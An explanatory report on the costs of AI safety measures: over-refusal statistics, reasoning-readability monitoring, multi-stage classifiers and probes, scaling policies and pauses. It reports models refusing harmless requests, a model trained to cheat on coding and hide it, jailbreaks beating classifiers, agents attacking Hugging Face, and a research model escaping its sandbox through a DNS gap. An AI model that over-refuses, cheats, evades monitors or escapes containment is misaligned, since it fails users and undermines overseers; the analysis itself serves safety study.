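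Training on the same SafeChain data lowered DeepSeek-32B's reasoning accuracy by one point and that of the other two models by seven or eight. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek-32B lost less because a related DeepSeek model had written the data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Rewriting the DirectRefusal data to resemble the target model's own output raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training, while maintaining safety. The more the data differed from a model's own writing, the more reasoning ability the model lost. Much of the measured safety tax therefore seems to come from unsuitable training data rather than from safety itself, just as the effects of harmful mutations that spread along with a resistance gene can be mistaken for a cost of resistance.

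More careful training can remove most of the loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained DeepSeek models on safety and reasoning tasks together. Each kind of task pushes the model's parameters in some direction. If the safety direction s partly opposes the reasoning direction r, their method replaces s with

s − [(s · r) / |r|²] r

which removes the opposing part. With s = (1, −1) and r = (0, 1), for example, the corrected direction is (1, 0).

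The baseline was again the same model before safety training. Averaged over five tests of maths, coding and knowledge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 45.9 to 47.4, one with 7 billion fell from 65.5 to 64.8 and one with 14 billion rose from 73.4 to 73.8. A model with 671 billion parameters fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU, a knowledge test. Some individual scores changed more than the averages, such as the 7-billion model's score on one coding test, which fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The small gains may be due to chance, since one of the maths tests has only 30 questions.

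The benefit of the correction is also less clear than the averages suggest. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only one to three points lower on the two reasoning tests that Sun and colleagues reported for that comparison. Five rival methods lowered the same model's average score by two to six points. The 31-point loss in s1.1-32B therefore looks more like an effect of crude training data than a typical effect of safety measures.

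*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to the text a model first learns from, to make it better aligned later, had only a marginal effect on its general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises researchers to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A safety-trained model can keep its reasoning ability and still be less useful because it refuses requests it should answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal and test for it with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

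Sun and colleagues compared several ways of training the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of such prompts. The safety score is the average of two tests with harmful prompts, and a higher score means a safer model.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 5% | 52 |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59 |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97 |
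| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 48% | 99 |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22% | 96 |

Adding harmless examples to the training data more than halved the model's refusals of harmless prompts and lowered its safety score by three points. But the model still refused almost five times as many harmless prompts as it had before safety training. The near-zero loss in reasoning performance also seems to have been measured on the version that refused 48% of harmless prompts, because the safety scores published for the main 7-billion model match that version. A test of maths and coding would have missed most of the training's drawbacks.

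These percentages apply to prompts that researchers chose because they look dangerous, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user meets a refusal. Older tests, by contrast, can miss over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on the classic over-refusal tests and found the tests close to saturated, with little room left to reveal a problem. Similarly, a real cost of immunity can fail to appear in experiments on well-fed flies.

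Specialised work shows much larger differences. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models. The prompts came in groups of three that asked for the same kind of task but differed in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or a toxin or similar high-risk protein. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6, which had the highest rate, must have refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts, since they made up a third of the total.

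But a low refusal rate does not necessarily show good judgement. DeepSeek V3.2 refused under 1% of the research prompts, but it also refused only one of 75 attempts with openly harmful prompts. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtract the share of harmless prompts refused from the share of high-risk ones refused. Grok 4.20 had the best result, 0.787 out of 1, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more cautious than earlier versions but no better at detecting high-risk prompts, and it did 65% worse than they did on this measure.

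Refusals are also more disruptive when a model carries out a long series of steps, because one refusal stops the whole job. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a refusal, about 40% of jobs would fail.

In the newest models, many refusals come from a classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them. (Running it also uses computing.) Several research groups encountered these blocks while trying to measure something else:

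- *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate an environment in text. Anthropic's safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5 on 64% of the items and Claude Fable 5 on 80%.
- *EnigmaForge* (2026) hides puzzles in stories. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on none. Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered, so the filter had concealed a very able model.
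- *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) includes a test on rare diseases, in which Fable 5 produced six usable responses and scored 0.36%. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 scored between 21% and 28%. Anthropic's documentation describes an older model taking over after a refusal, but the researchers' logs show no sign of this in any of 1,945 refused items.

A model has no single refusal rate, just as a fruit fly has no single cost of immunity. Small changes in wording can decide whether a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure outcome did. Claude Opus 5 never refused in that study, although Anthropic's safeguards had blocked most of its work on GlobeBench.

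### The cost of readable reasoning

People, or another model, can read a model's written reasoning and notice a bad plan before the model acts on it. But developers pay for every token, or short piece of text, that a model reads or writes, so they have a reason to train models to reason more briefly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the effect of this training on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. Training for brevity lowered the average rating on GPQA questions from 3.79 to 3.48.

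They then trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative about its final output, without telling it what a monitor would look for. This recovered 56% of the lost readability and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On AIME, a maths competition, it recovered only 24% of the lost readability and kept 73% of the saving. Performance on AIME and on a broad knowledge test stayed the same or improved.

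In another experiment, a model's work improved along with the readability of its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to cheat on coding tasks and hide it, then gave it the same kind of readability training. The share of tasks it solved honestly rose from 11% to 49%, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 37% of the remaining cheating, up from 1%. The benefit is large, but a normal model would have less to gain because it wouldn't have been trained to cheat.

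Training a model to write answers that a weaker system can check may also reduce its accuracy, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, call a legibility tax. They propose having one model find the right answer and a second rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that readability sometimes improves as a by-product of training on reasoning tasks, but that its link to ability is weak and variable. One small model that became very readable after training on instruction-following performed substantially worse.

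### Money and time

Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, including researchers' time, human raters' pay, software and computing. Safety training itself can take very little computing. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B for safety in 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors. Larger models need more, and Sun and colleagues used 1,024 AI chips for their 671-billion-parameter model.

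Canale examines how quickly this effort grows with model size. In older data on small text classifiers, the computing needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. In Canale's own experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computing needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the estimated exponent was 0.89, too uncertain to tell whether the effort grows more slowly than the model. Safety work could become a smaller part of the budget as models grow, but these experiments cover only a few failures, most of them simple.

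Delay is harder to measure from outside, because nobody can observe when a company would have released the same model without the safety work. Leike's figures from inside OpenAI put the delay at nine months for GPT-3 and about three months by 2022, when the team could reuse its data and code. Leike did not expect the delay to keep shrinking automatically, because more capable models will eventually need new methods. Pauses in training can add to the delay.

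### Which costs are maintenance and which are activation

Most of these costs can be sorted in the same way as those of an immune system.

| Cost | Type |
|---|---|
| Lower ability on ordinary tasks | Maintenance |
| Longer, more readable reasoning | Maintenance |
| Staff, data and computing for safety training | Maintenance, mostly paid once per model |
| Refusing a harmful request | Activation, usually small |
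| Refusing a harmless request | Activation, through a false alarm |
| Later release | Fits neither well |
| Better performance after safety training | Fits neither, because it is a gain |

Developing safety measures is like growing an immune organ, except that the developer can copy the finished model for millions of users at almost no extra cost. Delay fits the comparison poorly because the resulting loss depends on what customers and competitors do in the meantime. Refusing a harmless question fits the definition of an activation cost, but the person who asked bears most of it. The developer loses only if that person complains or leaves.

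### Does the safer developer lose?

In Leike's competitive argument, several companies have equally capable models, and one makes its model safer in a way that makes it worse at something customers want. Those customers move to a competitor, which is easy if they use the model through a programming interface, and the safer model loses market share. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator with conservative restrictions. Fewer people adopted it than its less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, though Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways.

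One reply is that customers will pay for a model that reliably does what they ask. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to an ordinary model of similar size, which supports this. But they were choosing a more helpful model, and helpfulness is only one aim of safety measures. Leike pointed out that this preference did not account for content restrictions. If a filter keeps blocking a doctor's questions about rare diseases, the doctor has good reason to try another company's model.

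Another reply is that rules can require every competitor to do safety work. Leike's argument applies only where nobody enforces a common standard, and Christiano's first approach includes helping developers coordinate so that they all pay the tax. Such a rule removes the advantage of skipping safety work among the companies it covers, but users still face unnecessary refusals. It may also favour large companies. Leike estimated that most of the development cost does not depend on the size of the model, so it would be a heavier burden on a company with a small model.

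Research can also reduce the burden of safety measures. There is fairly strong evidence that better training data and methods have made large losses in reasoning ability small. The evidence is weaker for refusals of harmless requests. SAVeR² still left a model refusing 22% of the harmless prompts in its tests, and some of the highest refusal rates come from models released in 2026. Developers could also limit the most burdensome safeguards to the few requests that look dangerous.

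The competitive argument is weaker when a developer uses AI for its own safety research, because it isn't selling that work to customers. Suppose this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model. Even a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%, which Leike thought could be acceptable. Delay would still matter, because safety research may come too late to be useful if it falls behind the models it is meant for.

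## AI safeguards triggered by a suspicious request or user

Most requests to a public AI model are harmless, so the company that runs it can screen them all cheaply and save its most thorough check for the few that look suspicious. This works like an induced defence, with a sensor that is always on and a response that usually isn't. A typical sequence is:

1. A user sends a request, and a cheap detector scores how likely it is to be harmful.
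2. If the score is below a threshold, the model answers as usual. The detector keeps scoring the answer as the model writes it, because an innocent-looking request can still lead to a harmful answer.
3. If the score passes the threshold at any point, the service sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier.
4. If the second check finds nothing wrong, the answer continues. Otherwise the service stops it, and either refuses the request or hands it to a weaker model.

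The delay in such a system is measured in words rather than hours, but it still matters because the service can't take back text a user has already read.

### From one check to two

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began without a second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that ran on all traffic, one scoring users' requests and the other scoring the model's answers. They were meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow (explaining school chemistry, for example) and what to block (obtaining restricted chemicals). A language model turned the list into example conversations, which the researchers used to train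 the classifiers.

Researchers first tested a strict prototype of the safeguard by inviting 405 people to break it, for rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

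The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. With it, Claude refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without it. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed and raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic did not find it statistically significant.

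Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built the successor in steps. Some attacks had worked because the original system scored answers separately from requests, so the researchers replaced its two classifiers with one that scores both together. This more than halved the rate of serious failures but used 50% more computing. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced that smaller classifier with a probe, a detector that uses the model's internal activity and needs very little computing.

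| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (original pair = 100) | Traffic sent to a second stage | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per million attempts to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100 | None | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 150 | None | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | About 10% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

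A serious failure here is an attack that got more than five of the target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much computing as the model itself, down from 23.7%.

The saving follows from a short formula:

cost of screening = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

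The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange and checks 10% of exchanges, screening uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange, 77% of it in the first stage. With the probe, which uses almost no compute, and 5.5% of exchanges sent to the second stage, the average falls to 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. Most of this saving came from cutting the compute used by the permanent first stage to almost nothing, and only a little from sending fewer exchanges to the second stage.

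Oversensitivity also does less harm in a first stage, because false alarms there lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Out of 10,000 exchanges, the probe escalates about 550 and the system refuses five. The second stage therefore clears about 99% of what the probe flags, much as the mechanisms that restrain an immune response limit the harm when it is triggered too readily.

The drop in refusals is less clear than the drop in computing cost. Anthropic describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the original pair of classifiers, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop was closer to a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also counts every refused request, and some were presumably harmful, so the false-alarm rate is lower by an unknown amount.

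The evidence on protection has a similar weakness, because serious failures were rare in every system. The original pair had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and the final system had one in 198,000. At the original rate, the final system would be expected to have 3.7 failures, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together provide stronger evidence, with eight failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the two-stage system without the probe, but this took considerable effort and automated tools.

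A successful jailbreak may also be less useful to an attacker than it seems, because it can make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to questions from the science test GPQA, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

### Reading the model's internal activity

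As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training determines w and b. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only this calculation. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

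A single odd word can briefly raise a probe's score, so the researchers averaged scores over 16 tokens during training to count only sustained signs of harm. They also gave most weight to the highest-scoring passages. Otherwise the probe would have learned to score harmless openings as harmful because some conversations that began that way turned harmful later.

Researchers tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to obtain forbidden information, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe, which did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so on its own it would be poorly suited to a working chemist. Probes and separate classifiers also tend to make different mistakes, so a combined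 score worked better than either alone. The final system gives the probe 55% of the weight and the second classifier 45%.

Other developers use or study similar arrangements. OpenAI has used a fast classifier to pick out biology-related content before running a check that takes more computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, cites several studies in which probes screened traffic for a language-model classifier, and one that used only probes, each needing more computation than the last. It traces the general idea to a 2001 program for finding objects in images, whose first layer used little computation to reject most of the candidates.

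### Handing the request to a weaker model

When a safeguard refuses a harmless user's request, the user gets no answer. Anthropic chose a milder response when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the service told the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement.

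A fallback reduces the harm from a false alarm, so by the smoke detector principle Anthropic could use a more sensitive trigger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless so that it can be more confident of catching harmful ones. The company made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Even so, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The two-stage classifier refused a far smaller share, 0.05% of requests, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's safeguards covered a much wider range of topics.

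Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August it introduced a retrained classifier that cut fallbacks to a weaker model on biology queries by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday medical and educational questions. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

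Later versions of Fable further reduced how often safeguards intervened. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than before. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

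A detector can block fewer requests without becoming more accurate, since raising its threshold also reduces blocks but lets more attacks through. Blocks fell with Fable 5.1 partly because Anthropic changed its policy to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. An outsider would need the miss rate before and after the change to check how much the detector itself improved.

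Telling users about a fallback helps to correct mistakes, because people can complain only about interventions they notice. Anthropic didn't do this everywhere at first. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Someone whose harmless work triggered the hidden limit would have seen only a worse answer, and might have blamed the model.

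### Different safeguards for different users

A request to test a program for security holes could come from the company that wrote it or from a criminal. The words may be identical, so even a very good classifier can't always tell the two apart. Information about the user can help.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme for their field. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers it if it concerns biology. Approval doesn't remove every restriction. With Mythos 5.1, for example, approved life scientists got looser safeguards for their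 own research, but the other safeguards stayed in place. Some customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws, whose limits replace vetting.

A less sensitive trigger can make sense for approved users, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 9% of its alarms are correct. If vetting reduces that rate to one in 100,000, only about 0.1% of alarms are correct, and the classifier interrupts more than 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. The argument depends on the vetting, because someone who steals an approved account or lies successfully on an application faces weaker safeguards than an ordinary user would.

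Comparing two versions of one model gives an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance, much as researchers compared genetically identical aphids with and without a protective bacterium. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks, the model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1. Part of the gap may be chance. Some models lose reasoning ability in safety training, but this model keeps the ability behind the missing five points, and approved users can still use it. The safeguards also affect users unevenly, and someone whose work never resembles hacking or biology may lose nothing.

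### Can a developer concentrate the safety tax?

Leike argued that a developer who accepts a large alignment tax will lose customers to one who doesn't. One reply is that the developer need not accept the tax on everything an AI system does. Most actions by an AI agent could not cause a catastrophe even if they went badly wrong, so a developer could use ordinary agents for those. For the few actions that could, such as changing how an advanced model is trained, it could use very expensive precautions like a specially vetted model or much more checking of each step.

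Suppose that 0.1% of actions are critical, and that the safer method costs 100 times as much as the ordinary one. The average cost per action is then

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

or about 10% more than with no precautions. Treating every action this way would add 9,900%. If the developer can pick out the right 0.1%, the competitive argument loses most of its force.

But something has to pick them out. Let q be the share of actions that are critical, h the share of those that the trigger catches, f the share of other actions that it flags by mistake, and k the cost of the safer method relative to the ordinary one. Then

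overhead = (k − 1) × [qh + (1 − q)f]

A trigger that catches 95% of critical actions and flags 1% of the rest gives

99 × [0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01] = 99 × 0.01094 = 1.08

This is an overhead of about 108%, roughly eleven times the original estimate. In a million actions, the trigger correctly flags 950 and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 ordinary actions, and most of the money goes to these.

| Ordinary actions flagged by mistake | Overhead | Share of flagged actions that are false alarms |
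|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 10.4% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 51% |
| 1% | 108% | 91% |
| 5% | 504% | 98% |

The saving therefore depends on few false alarms. To keep the overhead near 10%, the false-alarm rate has to be well below the share of actions that are critical, which is hard when only one in 1,000 is critical. Catching 99% of critical actions instead of 95% would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overhead if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. But a trigger sensitive enough to catch more critical actions would probably also flag more ordinary ones.

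Existing classifiers suggest that a series of checks could meet this standard for some purposes. If every exchange that Anthropic's probe escalated went straight to a check using 100 times the compute of the exchange itself, the overhead would be about 540%. If only the 0.05% of exchanges that failed the combined check went on to it, the overhead would be about 5%, plus roughly 1% for the screening. However, these classifiers look for requests about weapons, and the researchers had plenty of examples to train them on. It may be much harder to recognise which of an agent's ordinary-looking actions could lead to disaster, and an agent that recognises what triggers the larger check might avoid triggering it.

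If critical AI actions can be restricted to a narrow channel, a developer can reduce the guesswork by applying the expensive method to everything in it. Companies restrict payments in a similar way. They let a few trusted people make payments and have everyone else send them requests, rather than giving every employee access to the bank account and watching for suspicious payments. Checking everything in the channel is closer to a permanent defence of the most valuable tissue, as optimal defence theory predicts for plants, than to an induced one. It leads to few false alarms, but gives no protection against a dangerous action that nobody thought to put in the channel.

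Another proposal is to sell the expensive, safer agents and let customers decide which jobs to use them for. Some would certainly pay to protect an important database, but customers would probably buy too little protection, because they will mainly pay to avoid their own losses and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

### What has to stay on

The overhead formula leaves out the cost of maintaining the trigger, which the developer pays even if nobody attacks. Now that a probe can do the first screening, computing is a small part of that cost, and staff are probably the larger part. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It later said it was creating a team to monitor reports of new jailbreaks around the clock.

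Classifiers need continual work to stay accurate. To reduce the false alarms in biology, Anthropic staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier, then checked that it still caught harmful requests. Fixing misses can create new false alarms. In June, Anthropic trained an extra classifier that blocked a newly reported way around Fable 5's safeguards more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A probe depends on one model's activations, so a new model is likely to need a new probe. The company also has to keep the weaker model running and check applications from people who want looser safeguards.

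With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms. Every customer lost some privacy as a result, even those who never triggered a safeguard. After complaints, the company announced a system that lets businesses store the data on infrastructure they control, and allowed eligible customers to use the model without data retention until the system was ready.

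Much of this work costs about the same whether a service handles a thousand requests a day or a million, so a small developer pays more per request. In the simple comparison of defences, if a sensor costs too much to maintain, an induced defence is never the best choice, whatever the level of risk. A small developer might therefore do better to block a dangerous subject entirely. Anthropic nearly did this with biology when it launched Fable 5, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

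## AI safeguards triggered by new capabilities or incidents

A developer can also tighten its safeguards because of what a new model can do or something a model has already done. These triggers apply to a whole model, or to all of a company's training, rather than to one conversation. Responding takes hours to months because people have to interpret the evidence, agree on what to do, and often build something new.

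### Thresholds and consequences

Most company safety frameworks follow an if-then pattern. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and tests whether new models reach it. If one does, the company has to strengthen its security, restrict the model's release or stop developing it until the right safeguards exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and measures to protect model weights in eleven. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

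OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders, who are overseen by a committee of the board, can reject its advice.

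The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

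A commitment to pause when safeguards are late gives a company a reason to start building them before its test results are clear, because a pause would lose it time. Without the commitment, the company can carry on while it builds them, and much of the risk falls on the public. Anthropic (2026) reports that its policy created this incentive inside the company and prompted it to develop better classifiers for dangerous content.

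### Switching on ASL-3

Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* sets out the reasoning, which went roughly as follows:

1. **An early warning.** Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous model, did not need ASL-3, but that a model in the near future might.
2. **Preparation.** The company began developing and testing the stricter safeguards before it had a model that clearly needed them.
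3. **An unclear result.** Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled out a need for anything stricter than ASL-3.
4. **Activation.** It released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, and kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

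The policy's wording made this outcome more likely. It required stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it, so uncertainty alone could trigger them. This makes sense under the smoke detector principle if an unnecessary activation does much less harm than a missed danger.

The new safeguards included Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One of these controls limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold the weights. If, to use invented figures, the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give security staff more time to notice. Such a limit slows the attack, so less harm happens before the defence responds, even if the response is no faster.

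Waiting for proof would have taken a long time. In February 2026, nine months after the activation, Anthropic still described its models' biological risk as ambiguous. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

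ASL-3 was a step up in Anthropic's safeguards, but for users it was always on because the classifiers screened everyone's conversations with the model. Anthropic has kept improving these safeguards, so the option to remove them has mattered little so far.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which Anthropic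 will grade itself, and regular reports on the risks from its models. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them. Anthropic could take precautions itself in such cases, but ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.
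- **Slow governments.** The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would prompt wider action. Politics had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that one company cannot build.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting weights from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

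Competition was also part of the argument. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in Anthropic alone restricting itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". Leike makes the same point about the alignment tax, but about lost performance rather than lost time.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some went further and argued that no AI company's safety promises now deserve any trust. This criticism has force even if Anthropic's reasons are good. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels at which it expected that sacrifice to be greatest. However, keeping the promise might have tempted the company to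 define ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, an option Anthropic says it considered and rejected.

The change also affects how quickly a response can come. An if-then commitment settles part of the decision in advance, when nobody yet has a product to delay. A flexible policy leaves more to decide after the warning arrives, when decision-makers have more evidence but also face more commercial pressure.

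### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed actual failures. In July, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately barred frontier models in its research clusters from executing code or using tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

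On 25 July, Fortune reported that experts thought OpenAI's models might already have passed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have passed it. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued.

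Under the framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A two-week partial pause looks mild by comparison, but OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra, and even a full halt could be short because it ends once the company has specified its own safeguards. OpenAI now rates both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, and in practice the threshold has led to more safeguards rather than an end to development.

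The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. A research model was supposed to answer a question using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot through it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the pause to training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. It planned to replace the stopped run with a new one with better alignment training.

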